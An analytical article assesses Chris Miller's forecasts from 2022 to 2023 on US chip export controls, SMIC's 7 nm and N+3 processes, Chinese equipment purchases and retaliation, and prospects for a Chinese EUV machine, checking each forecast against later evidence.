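# Chris Miller's predictions on US chip export controls and Chinese semiconductors

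## The chips, the controls and the starting point in 2022

Chris Miller is an American historian at Tufts University's Fletcher School and a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. His first three books were about Russia and the Soviet Union. The fourth, *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry, came out in October 2022, days before the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. It became a bestseller and won the Financial Times Business Book of the Year award and, in 2023, a prize from the Council on Foreign Relations. People in Washington listened to Miller largely because of the book's timing. Policymakers had just adopted a policy that depended heavily on an industry few of them knew, and his book explained that industry to lay readers.

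Miller had finished the book before the new rules appeared. The economist Barry Eichengreen, reviewing it in *Foreign Affairs*, noted that it reached no conclusion on whether export controls would slow China's chip industry. Miller's answer is mostly in what he wrote and said afterwards.

### Foundries, nodes and lithography

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. TSMC in Taiwan leads the business. SMIC, based in Shanghai, is the largest foundry in China and ranked third in the world in 2025 with 5.3% of the market, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

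Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process, called a node, after a length, such as 14 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. A smaller number means denser transistors, but nothing on a 7 nm chip has to measure seven nanometres, so competent people can disagree about whether a given chip is really 7 nm. Engineers compare foundries' processes by the spacing between repeated features (the pitch) and the number of transistors per square millimetre.

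Lithography prints the patterns onto the silicon with light. The older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nm in the most advanced models. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, so they can print much finer lines in one exposure. The Dutch firm ASML has a global monopoly on EUV machines (*Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi University).

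A factory without EUV can still make fine features by multi-patterning, which splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and exposes the same layer several times. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares this to building up a detailed image from overlaid stencils. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way, without EUV. In *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, the semiconductor analyst Scotten Jones (2022) worked out that quadruple patterning with DUV can produce lines 20 nm apart, which is fine enough even for a 3 nm process. But the factory must then use many additional masks to cut those lines into useful shapes, the chip's designers have to obey tighter rules, and costs rise sharply. On his account, a factory without EUV can physically go beyond 7 nm, but each further step is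 more expensive.

Each added exposure raises costs by taking more machine time and by risking new defects, which lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest textbook model, defects land at random with an average density D, and the share of chips of area A that escape them is e^(−DA). At half a defect per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration, a chip of 0.2 square centimetres yields about 90%, and one of 6 square centimetres, the scale of a large AI processor, about 5%. (Real manufacturers do better than this with big chips, partly by switching off the damaged parts and selling the rest.) A foundry can thus produce working chips at a new node well before it can supply a phone maker or a data centre at an acceptable price. A forecast about "reaching" a node could therefore refer to making chips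 in a laboratory, for a niche product or for tens of millions of phones, which are very different achievements.

### The controls from 2018 to 2024

The first restriction was probably the most consequential, and it required no new American rule. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine, priced at about $150 million, to a Chinese customer that press reports identified as SMIC. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, the Commerce Department audited the machine to see whether American parts made up more than 25% of its value, which would have let Washington block the sale directly. They did not, so American officials lobbied the Dutch instead. The export licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch did not renew it. Three years later ASML had still not shipped an EUV machine to mainland China, according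 to Bloomberg's *China's Top Chipmaker Makes Big Tech Advances Despite US Curbs* (2022).

The US government meanwhile restricted sales to individual companies. In 2019 it put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on the Entity List, which requires American firms to get a licence before selling to the companies named. In 2020 it extended the licence requirement to any factory worldwide that used American technology to make chips for Huawei (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). In December 2020 the US Department of Commerce added SMIC to the list, with a policy of denying licences by default for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below.

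Explaining the reasoning to reporters that day, an official said that SMIC was still producing mostly at older nodes and that to get to production at 10 nm and below "they certainly would need a U.S. tool", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). The weak point was the word "uniquely", because a machine that serves a 14 nm line and a 7 nm line equally well is not uniquely required for either. Bloomberg noted that SMIC had told analysts in mid-2020 that much of its 14 nm equipment could make more advanced chips. The government also kept granting licences. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that it approved exports worth over $100 billion to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, although the value of a licence is a ceiling on sales and does not show what the companies bought.

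The rules of 7 October 2022 covered the whole country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the announcement by the Commerce Department's export-control agency, set out three main restrictions:

- Sellers needed a licence to send China advanced AI chips, or computers containing them.
- Suppliers needed a licence to equip any factory in China making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that replaced flat ones at about that node. Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, and foreign-owned ones a case-by-case review. Separate thresholds applied to memory chips.
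- "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, needed a licence to support production at such factories.

For SMIC, the 2022 controls moved the threshold for restrictions from 10 nm to 16 nm, which covered the 14 nm process it already had. They also based the restriction on what a factory produced, so a supplier could no longer defend a sale by showing that the tool had other uses.

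Two more rounds of controls followed. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the slightly weakened AI chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2022 limits, and it tightened the rules on chipmaking tools. The Netherlands had agreed that March to restrict its most advanced DUV machines. In December 2024 the bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI processors need beside them, along with equipment useful for multi-patterning, and it added 140 Chinese entities to its list. The bureau said in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that this package was meant to "further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI. Predictions made in late 2022 about how the controls would work were therefore about rules that would change twice in the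 next 26 months.

### SMIC's 7 nm mining chip

By the time *Chip War* was published, SMIC had already passed the limit set by the 2020 listing. On 19 July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study how they are made, reported that SMIC appeared to have used 7 nm technology for a chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine from the Chinese company MinerVa. MinerVa said on its website that mass production had begun in July 2021 but did not name the manufacturer. An unnamed person familiar with the matter confirmed the finding to Bloomberg. SMIC declined to comment and did not mention 7 nm in its financial statements, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top chip maker SMIC achieves 7-nm tech breakthrough*.

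Observers debated for some weeks whether the chip should be called 7 nm. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* cautiously described a step that might lead to "a true 7nm process" with scaled-down memory cells as well as logic. The trade journalist Peter Clarke, in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, noted that the industry had generally considered SMIC's next process closer to 10 nm. Jones saw merit in both views. The main pitches he checked were no tighter than those of TSMC's 10 nm process, but SMIC had arranged its circuits more compactly than TSMC did at that node, giving 89 million transistors per square millimetre, very close to the first 7 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. He called it a 7 nm "class" process. In August, TechInsights dropped its earlier caution in *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*.

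SMIC had made 7 nm logic when judged by density, which is the better test. The missing memory cells still matter because a phone or AI processor needs a lot of on-chip memory, whereas a mining chip repeats one simple calculation and needs little.

The title of the August comparison goes beyond what a teardown can establish. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, TechInsights' published answers to questions about the find, Jason Abt wrote that the analysis shows structures, materials and dimensions, and that nobody can tell from these which machines made the chip. SMIC certainly lacked EUV, but it had bought a great deal of other foreign equipment, and ASML had kept shipping older lithography machines to China. The chip is therefore poor evidence that China could do without foreign tools, though it is good evidence that the controls in force before October 2022 failed to keep SMIC above 10 nm.

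Specialists had advance notice of the process. SMIC announced it early in 2020 and planned to start trial production at the end of that year, according to the TechInsights analyst Dan Hutcheson (2022) in *SEMICON West. SMIC's 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics*. In December 2020 SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, wrote in a resignation letter that he later withdrew that his team of 2,000 engineers had completed 7 nm development and could start trial production the following April, according to Tech Wire Asia's *While the US gathers allies, China silently achieved semiconductor breakthrough*. Hutcheson admitted that many people, including himself, "didn't believe it was commercially feasible".

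Nobody outside SMIC knew how many of these chips it could make. TechInsights' technical note, which Clarke quotes, called the miner a "low-volume production product", and Abt expected production capability to be "very limited". Both judgements were based on the known difficulty of making 7 nm chips without EUV, not on a count of wafers. The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis disagreed in *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. It argued that almost all the equipment on SMIC's 14 nm lines would also work at 7 nm, so SMIC should be able to ramp up to "very large volumes" over time, though it probably could not get beyond 7 nm without EUV.

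The miner could not settle the question, because MinerVa could have sold a respectable number of machines using few wafers and a very low yield. Each machine held 360 chips, and each chip measured only 19.3 square millimetres. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 3,500 chips of that size, enough for nearly ten machines if every chip worked and almost five if half of them failed. A chip that small is also very weak evidence of how well SMIC could make a large one.

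By October 2022 it was public knowledge that SMIC could make a 7 nm chip, so a forecast from then on could get little credit for saying so. It was still unclear whether SMIC could do this in volume and at a tolerable yield, whether it could go beyond 7 nm, and how long either would take. Some specialists had already made predictions. Jones wrote in September 2022 that SMIC could reasonably aim for a second-generation 7 nm process, or even 6 nm, in 2023, and that 5 nm without EUV was possible in theory but would be highly constrained and expensive. By then, TSMC and Samsung had been producing 5 nm chips for two years. An upgraded SMIC process did appear in 2023, in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, as Amanda Liang reported in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes.

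### How to judge the forecasts

Miller's public remarks mix forecasts, descriptions of the present and advice to governments. To use invented examples, "SMIC will not produce 5 nm chips in volume before 2026" is a forecast, "SMIC has no EUV machines" is a description, and "Washington should restrict the servicing of DUV machines" is advice. Only a forecast can come true or fail. A description is already right or wrong when he gives it, and advice can be good even if nobody takes it.

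A claim by Miller counts as a forecast if the date he made it is known and later evidence could contradict it. Each forecast is rated "borne out", "not borne out" or "not yet decidable". A forecast is not yet decidable if its deadline has not passed or if it depends on facts that SMIC and Huawei do not disclose, especially their yields.

The lag is the number of years between TSMC's volume production at a node and SMIC's at a comparable one. In July 2022 Bloomberg put 7 nm technology roughly four years behind the best that TSMC and Samsung then offered. That figure is not the lag, because it doesn't compare the dates on which TSMC and SMIC reached the same node. SMIC's starting date is also uncertain, since it depends on whether the mining chip, a small chip made in unknown quantities, counts as volume production.

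An article under Miller's own name is the best evidence of what he predicted. A transcript is the next best, because people speak more loosely than they write and transcribers make mistakes. A reporter's paraphrase is the weakest, because the reporter can easily leave out an "if", a "probably" or a number of years, and whether a forecast held up often depends on those words.

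## The forecasts of October 2022 to mid-2023

Miller made his first forecasts about the controls within days of their publication, when he answered questions by email for the political science site Good Authority (2022). Later that month, in the *Odd Lots* podcast episode *What the US Just Did to China's Semiconductor Industry*, Weisenthal and Alloway (2022) asked him what the rules would do and whether China could catch up. The economist Noah Smith asked him similar questions by email the following year for Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*.

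Judging by Smith's questions, that last interview dates from the second half of June 2023 or soon after. He mentions China's 21 May ban on the American memory maker Micron and Micron's plan, announced on 16 June, to expand its Chinese factory, but not the curbs on gallium and germanium that China announced on 3 July. Miller wrote the email answers himself, whereas the podcast is a lightly edited transcript.

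### Whether China could catch up

Miller told Good Authority that China would "likely catch up to today's cutting edge" at some point, but slowly and at great expense. He wrote that even if China replaced every imported chip and tool within a decade, it might still be behind, because the leaders would have moved on. On *Odd Lots* he called catching up possible "over some timeframe with some amount of expenditure", a claim no evidence could contradict because it gives no date or amount. He added that China might decide not to spend the money.

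Miller was more specific in the book, estimating that a cutting-edge, all-domestic supply chain would take China over a decade and cost well over a trillion dollars. Energy Skeptic's *Book review of “Chip War” and the Fragility of microchips*, a long set of extracts from the book, includes a figure that he probably based this on. Chip companies worldwide spend over $100 billion a year on factories and equipment, which adds up to over a trillion dollars in a decade. The comparison is rough, because China could supply itself without matching the whole world's capacity, but would also have to pay for expertise that the established companies already have.

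Miller concluded that Beijing was not really attempting an all-domestic supply chain and would settle for one without American companies. He thought even that was unrealistic, "except perhaps in the distant future" (quoted in Principus' *Chris Miller*).

Miller's pessimism was mostly about machines. A chip factory needs its tools to run almost without stopping, at a competitive price, so performing a process correctly a hundred times is not enough. He told Smith that if each of the hundreds of thousands of components in a lithography machine broke down once a year, the machine would basically never work. With 300,000 components (a number chosen for illustration), one would fail every 105 seconds on average. If any failure stopped the machine, each component would have to last nearly 6,000 years on average to keep stoppages down to one a week. Real machines tolerate some failures, and engineers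 replace worn parts early, but the components must still be very reliable.

Toolmakers advance by working closely with the factories that use their machines, and the best factories are TSMC's, Intel's and Samsung's. Chinese toolmakers have to learn from Chinese factories, which make fewer advanced chips. Miller called this a closed loop in which everything is "second or third best", with poor tools and weak factories holding each other back. The October 2022 rules also restricted the sale of components to Chinese toolmakers, which he saw as a deliberate attempt to make their progress harder.

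Miller compared China's task to catching a moving train, because the foreign companies keep improving. ASML was about to release a more precise version of its EUV machine, called high-numerical-aperture EUV, and it shipped the first one to Intel in December 2023.

The ten-year claim cannot be judged until October 2032. Even then it will be hard to prove wrong, because Miller said only that China "may" still be behind. In the book, he wrote that China would need half a decade to design competitive data-centre chips and the software around them, and "far longer" to manufacture them at home. Counting from publication, the half-decade ends in October 2027.

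Miller came closest to a testable forecast in December 2022, when he told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that he suspected the controls would be "partially effective" at keeping advanced AI chips out of China and "fairly effective at dramatically slowing" its progress towards leading-edge logic chips. He gave no dates or quantities, but the prediction about logic chips can at least be compared with what SMIC went on to make, starting with the processor in the Mate 60 Pro nine months later.

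### Purchases of foreign equipment

Miller told Weisenthal that in the short term the controls would lead China to buy "a lot less equipment from US suppliers", and less from Japanese and Dutch suppliers too, because "there's no point in buying half a production line". He made an exception for tools used at older nodes, which China could still get.

SEMI, the trade association of the equipment makers, publishes sales by region. Its figures and ASML's annual accounts show what happened:

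| Year | Chipmaking equipment sales in China (SEMI) | ASML's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $29.6 billion | €2.7 billion |
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | €2.9 billion |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | €7.3 billion |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | €10.2 billion |

Miller's forecast was right for about half a year, but it was a very poor guide to the next two years. In the first quarter of 2023, SEMI counted $5.9 billion of chipmaking equipment sales in China, 23% less than a year earlier, while sales worldwide rose by 9%. By the third quarter, the Chinese figure had reached $11.1 billion, a record at the time. His reasoning about half a production line proved wrong for the Dutch company ASML, whose sales in China more than tripled between 2022 and 2024.

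SEMI's totals do not separate foreign suppliers from Chinese ones, but an October 2025 report by the US House of Representatives' select committee on China gives figures for the five largest foreign toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML, and Japan's Tokyo Electron). It found that Chinese customers spent $38 billion with them in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and nearly two-fifths of the five companies' combined sales.

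Much of this growth fell within Miller's exception. ASML said its Chinese sales came mainly from factories making older kinds of chips. It had filled less than half of its Chinese orders during the shortage of 2021 and 2022, and it caught up in 2023 when customers elsewhere postponed their orders. But buyers of more advanced machines also had a reason to buy before January 2024, when the Dutch restrictions on the best DUV models took full effect.

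Nobody publishes a reliable split between advanced and mature-node tools. The distinction depends partly on how suppliers record sales, since many machines can serve both kinds of production line. A machine recorded as a mature-node sale can therefore add to China's advanced capacity later if its owner moves it or converts the line.

Miller's own book contained the main clue to the surge. In a passage extracted in Energy Skeptic, he wrote that Chinese factories were already "buying as much manufacturing equipment as possible" in case Washington tightened its rules. Washington did so in October 2022, but many tools remained on sale and the Dutch and Japanese rules were still to come, so Chinese companies had good reason to buy more.

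### Chinese retaliation

Miller said on *Odd Lots* that he was "not sure" China would take a dramatic retaliatory step, although he saw political pressure on it to do something. His main evidence was that Beijing had responded only with angry statements when Washington crippled Huawei, one of China's largest technology companies. China still imported most of its chips, its economy was weak, and its electronics companies wanted to keep their remaining foreign partners. He saw no obvious way for Beijing to hurt the United States more than it hurt itself.

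For the next seven months China did little beyond filing a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. Then it escalated in steps:

- In May 2023 China's internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips. Micron estimated that this put a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue at risk.
- In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its restrictions on DUV machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium, which goes into radio and power chips.
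- On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted HBM, China banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony.
- In April 2025 it required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines within weeks. In October it announced much wider rules, including case-by-case review of rare earths destined for making logic chips at 14 nm or below.

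The Micron ban was a measured step, since it did not cover consumer electronics and Chinese buyers could turn to South Korean suppliers. Miller barely treated it as retaliation. When Smith raised it, Miller answered that Beijing had long wanted to buy fewer foreign goods and that people should expect it to buy fewer foreign chips over time.

China's rare-earth controls were dramatic. The April round answered President Trump's tariffs, so it is weak evidence of how China responds to chip controls. The October round is much stronger evidence because it came ten days after the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Beijing used the threat of its October rules to get that ownership rule suspended. Under a truce that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed three weeks after the October round, both countries suspended these rules for a year.

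Miller's doubt proved correct as a forecast of how China would respond to the October 2022 rules, but his broader judgement that Beijing had no good way to retaliate proved wrong. He looked for Chinese leverage in the chip trade, where China was the weaker side, but China found it in minerals. His judgement still had some basis, because using that leverage risked driving China's customers to develop other suppliers, and Beijing took almost three years to use it on a large scale.

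### Smuggling or copying an EUV machine

Smith asked whether China might get ASML's machines through third countries. Miller put the likelihood "close to zero". ASML makes only dozens of its advanced machines a year, for a handful of customers. Moving one takes several aircraft, and ASML staff stay on site to keep it running. ASML knows where each of these machines is, whereas a smuggler can hide a box of AI chips among other boxes.

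Miller thought copying an EUV lithography machine would be easier than inventing one, but still "monumentally challenging". ASML had needed three decades to develop its own, with help from TSMC and Intel. The laser alone has 457,329 parts, according to *Chip War*, and a spy who stole the plans would still lack the engineers' experience. Miller wrote in the book that China might succeed "perhaps in a decade", at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but that the machine would no longer be cutting edge by then.

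In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. According to its unnamed sources, the team included former ASML engineers who had reverse-engineered the company's machines, and the team used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor. It generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The precision optics, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss, remained a major obstacle. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

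As far as anyone outside China knows, the smuggling forecast was correct, since nobody has reported a complete EUV machine reaching the country. But Miller's reasons applied only to whole machines. The Shenzhen team instead recruited people and collected parts, both of which are far easier to move.

It is too early to judge Miller's forecast about copying. A machine that produces the right light has passed an important test, but not the one Miller stressed, which is running reliably in a factory. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but customers did not sell chips made with its EUV machines until 2019. A second developer should need much less time, because it knows that the approach works and can study a finished product. If the Chinese team meets even the later date of 2030, it will beat the book's rough estimate by two years. Miller also told Smith that even if China built a complete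 set of EUV-era tools within five years, by mid-2028, it would still be "substantially behind the cutting edge". That forecast will very likely hold, because ASML has been shipping the next generation since 2023.

### Whether the controls spur self-sufficiency

Critics of the controls argued that China would learn to make everything itself, so American companies would lose their Chinese customers and Washington would lose its leverage. Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher of Carnegie China made a case against new restrictions in September 2022, before the October rules, in ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022). They began with SMIC's 7 nm mining chip and predicted that overly broad limits on older equipment would harm American chip companies and might do little to stop Chinese ones from innovating. They wanted Washington to focus on advancing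 the technology at home.

Their prediction about harm to American companies has not come true for the toolmakers, at least through 2024, when Chinese customers were buying more from them than ever. This is only a partial test, because the essay warned about the effects of restricting older equipment, which Washington mostly did not do.

When Smith put the self-sufficiency argument to him, Miller replied that it "gets the chronology backward". Chinese leaders had been calling for an end to reliance on American chips since at least 2014 and had been spending billions of dollars a year on it. Miller said a critic could still say that the controls would make this policy more effective, but he had not seen anyone explain how. He added that Chinese funding did not seem to have risen and that Beijing had learned nothing new about the dependence that had prompted the policy. He expected the loss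 of foreign tools and expertise to make catching up harder.

This rebuts the claim that the controls gave China the idea, but they could still have led China to pursue an existing goal harder. Miller himself had written in the book that American pressure might bring Chinese chipmakers more state support "than they'd otherwise have received", and in December 2022 he told Kuo that China was likely to respond to the controls by making more of its own chips. Even in the interview with Smith, he advised against major new restrictions, partly because China still believed that its best strategy was to spend billions on American chips. That reasoning assumes that harsher controls could change what China does.

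The reply also focuses on the government, although the companies had the stronger reason to change course. Before the controls, Chinese chip factories that wanted good yields bought American, Dutch or Japanese tools, regardless of what Beijing preferred. Once they could no longer count on getting those tools, they had to try Chinese ones and help the toolmakers fix them. Miller had said on *Odd Lots* that Chinese toolmakers lacked this kind of close collaboration. His account of how toolmakers improve therefore provides the explanation he told Smith he had not seen.

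Later evidence is consistent with the careful version but doesn't prove it. China's national chip investment fund started its first phase with 139 billion yuan in 2014, its second with 204 billion in 2019, and its third with 344 billion (about $47 billion) in May 2024. The fund was therefore growing before the October 2022 controls and grew somewhat faster after them. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, doubled its revenue from 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion in 2024. But its revenue had grown by about 60% in 2021, faster than in any year since.

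In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers to use domestic tools for at least half of the equipment in new capacity, the clearest sign of a change in policy. Beijing had wanted domestic tools for a decade but had not imposed such a quota, probably because it would have hurt Chinese chipmakers while better foreign machines were freely available. The controls restricted access to those machines, so a quota would do less harm. As a result, Chinese toolmakers have most likely improved faster, while the chipmakers who have to use their machines have had lower yields and slower progress.

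## The Mate 60 Pro and the five-year lag

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. The company gave few details of the processor, so TechInsights, working with Bloomberg, took the phone apart. It found a 7 nm chip called the Kirin 9000S, which Huawei had designed and SMIC had made. SMIC still had no EUV machines. It made the chip with N+2, an improved version of the N+1 process it had used for the 2022 mining chip.

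The Mate 60 Pro was only weak evidence against the October 2022 controls, because most of the development work came before them. The controls were meant to push Chinese factories back to processes older than 14 nm, but ten months later SMIC had advanced from a simple mining chip to a phone processor with dense memory. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports, however, that SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020. In 2021, SMIC mainly needed more practice with machines it already had.

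### Miller's reading of the phone

Before the launch, Miller had predicted slow and expensive progress, which one new chip could not contradict. He does not appear to have said by then that SMIC could not make 7 nm chips, either at all or in volume. His interviews from October 2022 to mid-2023 contain no such claim, but he spoke in public so often that he may have made it elsewhere.

In a *Financial Times* article that September, *What the most "Chinese" smartphone yet tells us about politics*, Miller wrote that SMIC had replicated a process that TSMC was already running at high volume in 2018. He said the chip had arrived "right on schedule", because SMIC usually introduces new processes five years after TSMC. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had given a similar estimate in March 2023. At a forum where Miller also spoke, Chang put China six years behind Taiwan, the Taipei Times (2023) reported.

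The half-decade rule fits SMIC's past but slightly overstates the lag. SMIC began producing 14 nm chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC's comparable 16 nm process. The rule is also less reassuring for Washington than it sounds. The restrictions were meant to delay SMIC, so a chip that arrived on schedule suggests that they had not yet done so. Miller's observation fits the view that the controls had failed just as well as the view that it was too early to tell. The rule is useful as a test when applied to later chips. TSMC began volume production at 5 nm in 2020, so SMIC's 5 nm was due in 2025.

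Miller also wrote that American chip companies would have no reason to lobby for access to the Chinese market if it looked lost. The market did not look lost to the toolmakers, at least, since their sales to China were still rising in 2024.

### Yield and volume

Two weeks after the launch, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) argued in SemiAnalysis's *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the controls were failing. They called N+2 a true 7 nm process with good yield. Their sources in China put the defect rate at about 0.14 per square centimetre, roughly double that of TSMC's 5 nm and 6 nm processes. The transistors in TechInsights' published images looked clean and uniform. Posts on Chinese forums also suggested that performance varied little from one Mate 60 Pro to another, whereas a foundry with poor yield would probably have let weaker chips through. They admitted that none of this was conclusive,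 and the defect figure was hearsay.

They thought SMIC could easily reach 30,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and repeated a rumour of 50,000. They expected a true 5 nm chip from Huawei and SMIC in 2025 or 2026.

American officials were more sceptical. On 19 September Raimondo said the government had "no evidence" that China could make 7 nm chips at scale. Her statement reflected what Washington knew three weeks after the launch and did not rule out large volumes later. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* gave a possible yield as low as 15%. Ray Yang of Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute told Li (2023), in *US-China tech war*, that SMIC could not make 5 nm chips without EUV. Yang also thought Huawei's success would probably last no more than a year, which proved wrong.

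Miller took neither side. On a Nikkei Asia panel in October 2023, he said the key question was how many phones with 7 nm chips Huawei would produce over the next 12 or 24 months, according to notes in the newsletter Geopolitechs. He expected to find out in 2024.

CSIS cited industry analysts who said Huawei expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all of them with chips made by SMIC. The market research firm Canalys later counted about 46 million Huawei phones shipped in mainland China that year, 37% more than in 2023. Some of those phones probably had older chips, and neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes SMIC's 7 nm capacity or yield.

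If Huawei sold anything like 40 million phones with SMIC's 7 nm chips in 2024, a rough calculation suggests that the yield was almost certainly far better than 15%. Huawei's flagship processor that year, the Kirin 9020, measures about 140 square millimetres, so a standard wafer has room for about 450 of them. With 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the simple yield model gives 82% working chips, and 40 million phones a year would take about 9,000 wafers a month. With a 15% yield, they would take about 50,000, well above the capacity that even SemiAnalysis was confident of.

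SMIC could therefore make 7 nm phone chips by the tens of millions, which the sceptics of 2023 had doubted. But it has not been able to make as many as Huawei wants. In AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026), Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, describes China's advanced chipmaking capacity as "very limited" and says that phone chips share it with the company's Ascend AI chips. Patel and colleagues had titled their discussion "SMIC Capacity Is Not Limited". They were probably closer to the truth than the officials on yield, but too optimistic about capacity.

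### Whether N+3 counts as 5 nm

SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared in the Kirin 9030, the processor of the Mate 80 phones that Huawei launched in November 2025. The lag now depends on what one compares it with:

| Comparison | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm, counting the mining chip | 2018 | 2021 or 2022 | 3 to 4 years |
| 7 nm, counting the Kirin 9000S | 2018 | 2023 | 5 years |
| 5 nm, if N+3 counts | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years |
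| 5 nm, if N+3 does not count | 2020 | not by December 2026 | more than 6 years |

SMIC kept almost exactly to Miller's schedule if N+3 is a 5 nm process; otherwise, it missed the date and the lag is still growing.

The evidence is strongly against counting it. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) described N+3 as a shrunken version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, still "significantly less scaled", meaning less miniaturised, than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, June 2026) reported SemiAnalysis's own teardown and called N+3 third-generation 7 nm. SemiAnalysis had just opened a laboratory to compete with TechInsights, so the two firms had no commercial reason to agree.

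The closest match to SMIC's N+3 is N6, a refinement of TSMC's 7 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner compare transistor density by averaging two common circuit blocks, with a 60% weight on a simple logic gate and 40% on a flip-flop, which stores one bit. On that measure, N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre and N6 fits 107.7 million, according to Huxiu's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the teardown. SMIC would need about 138 million to match TSMC's 5 nm process. SemiAnalysis thinks a future N+4 could in theory reach that density, but that it would be much harder than moving from N+2 to N+3 was.

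SMIC gained this density through clever layout and extensive multi-patterning. It placed each transistor's gate contact directly above the active part of the transistor, rather than to one side as in TSMC's N6, so each row of circuits could be shorter. It also used quadruple patterning to print its finest metal lines 32.5 nm apart. The lines in Intel's newest process, 18A, are 36 nm apart, as *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) highlights. This difference means little on its own, because Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which allows wider spacing on the front.

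*The Chip Insider*, TechInsights' newsletter, objected to that coverage's use of the phrase "significant advancement" for a company that TechInsights had placed four years behind in 2023 and now placed six years behind.

TechInsights' figures are best read as the age of the TSMC process that SMIC's best process matches, which is not quite the same as the lag. This age rises by a year every year until SMIC introduces a new process, and then drops. When the Mate 60 Pro came out, SMIC matched a process that was about five years old. By the end of 2024 that process was more than six years old, although SMIC's technology had not got worse. N+3 matched a process from 2020, which lowered the age to about five years, but by late 2026 it was six again. Part of the increase that TechInsights reported may therefore come from measuring just after a new chip in 2023 and some months after one in 2026.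 The last row of the table does not have this problem. TSMC started making 5 nm chips more than six years ago, and SMIC has no equivalent.

TSMC made Huawei's 2020 flagship processor, the Kirin 9000, on its 5 nm line, as Tom's Hardware noted. Five years later, Huawei was selling a flagship phone with a chip made on a less advanced process.

### SMIC at the end of 2026

Huawei launched the Mate 90 series on 1 October 2026. The basic model still uses the Kirin 9030, according to Chu (2026), *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, in the state-run *Global Times*. The most expensive model has a new chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, built with a technique that Huawei calls LogicFolding. It stacks layers of circuits, which shortens the connections between them and fits more transistors into the same footprint. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in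 "Tau Law V2" Paper* explained before the launch that the layers are still 7 nm-class silicon. Stacking also uses more wafers, which Huawei is already short of.

Huawei's phone shipments in China still rose 13% between January and August 2026, while the overall market shrank by 7%, according to the research firm IDC. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter, though that covers all its chips, including older kinds. SMIC has also licensed N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, according to Huxiu. This licensing may eventually ease the shortage.

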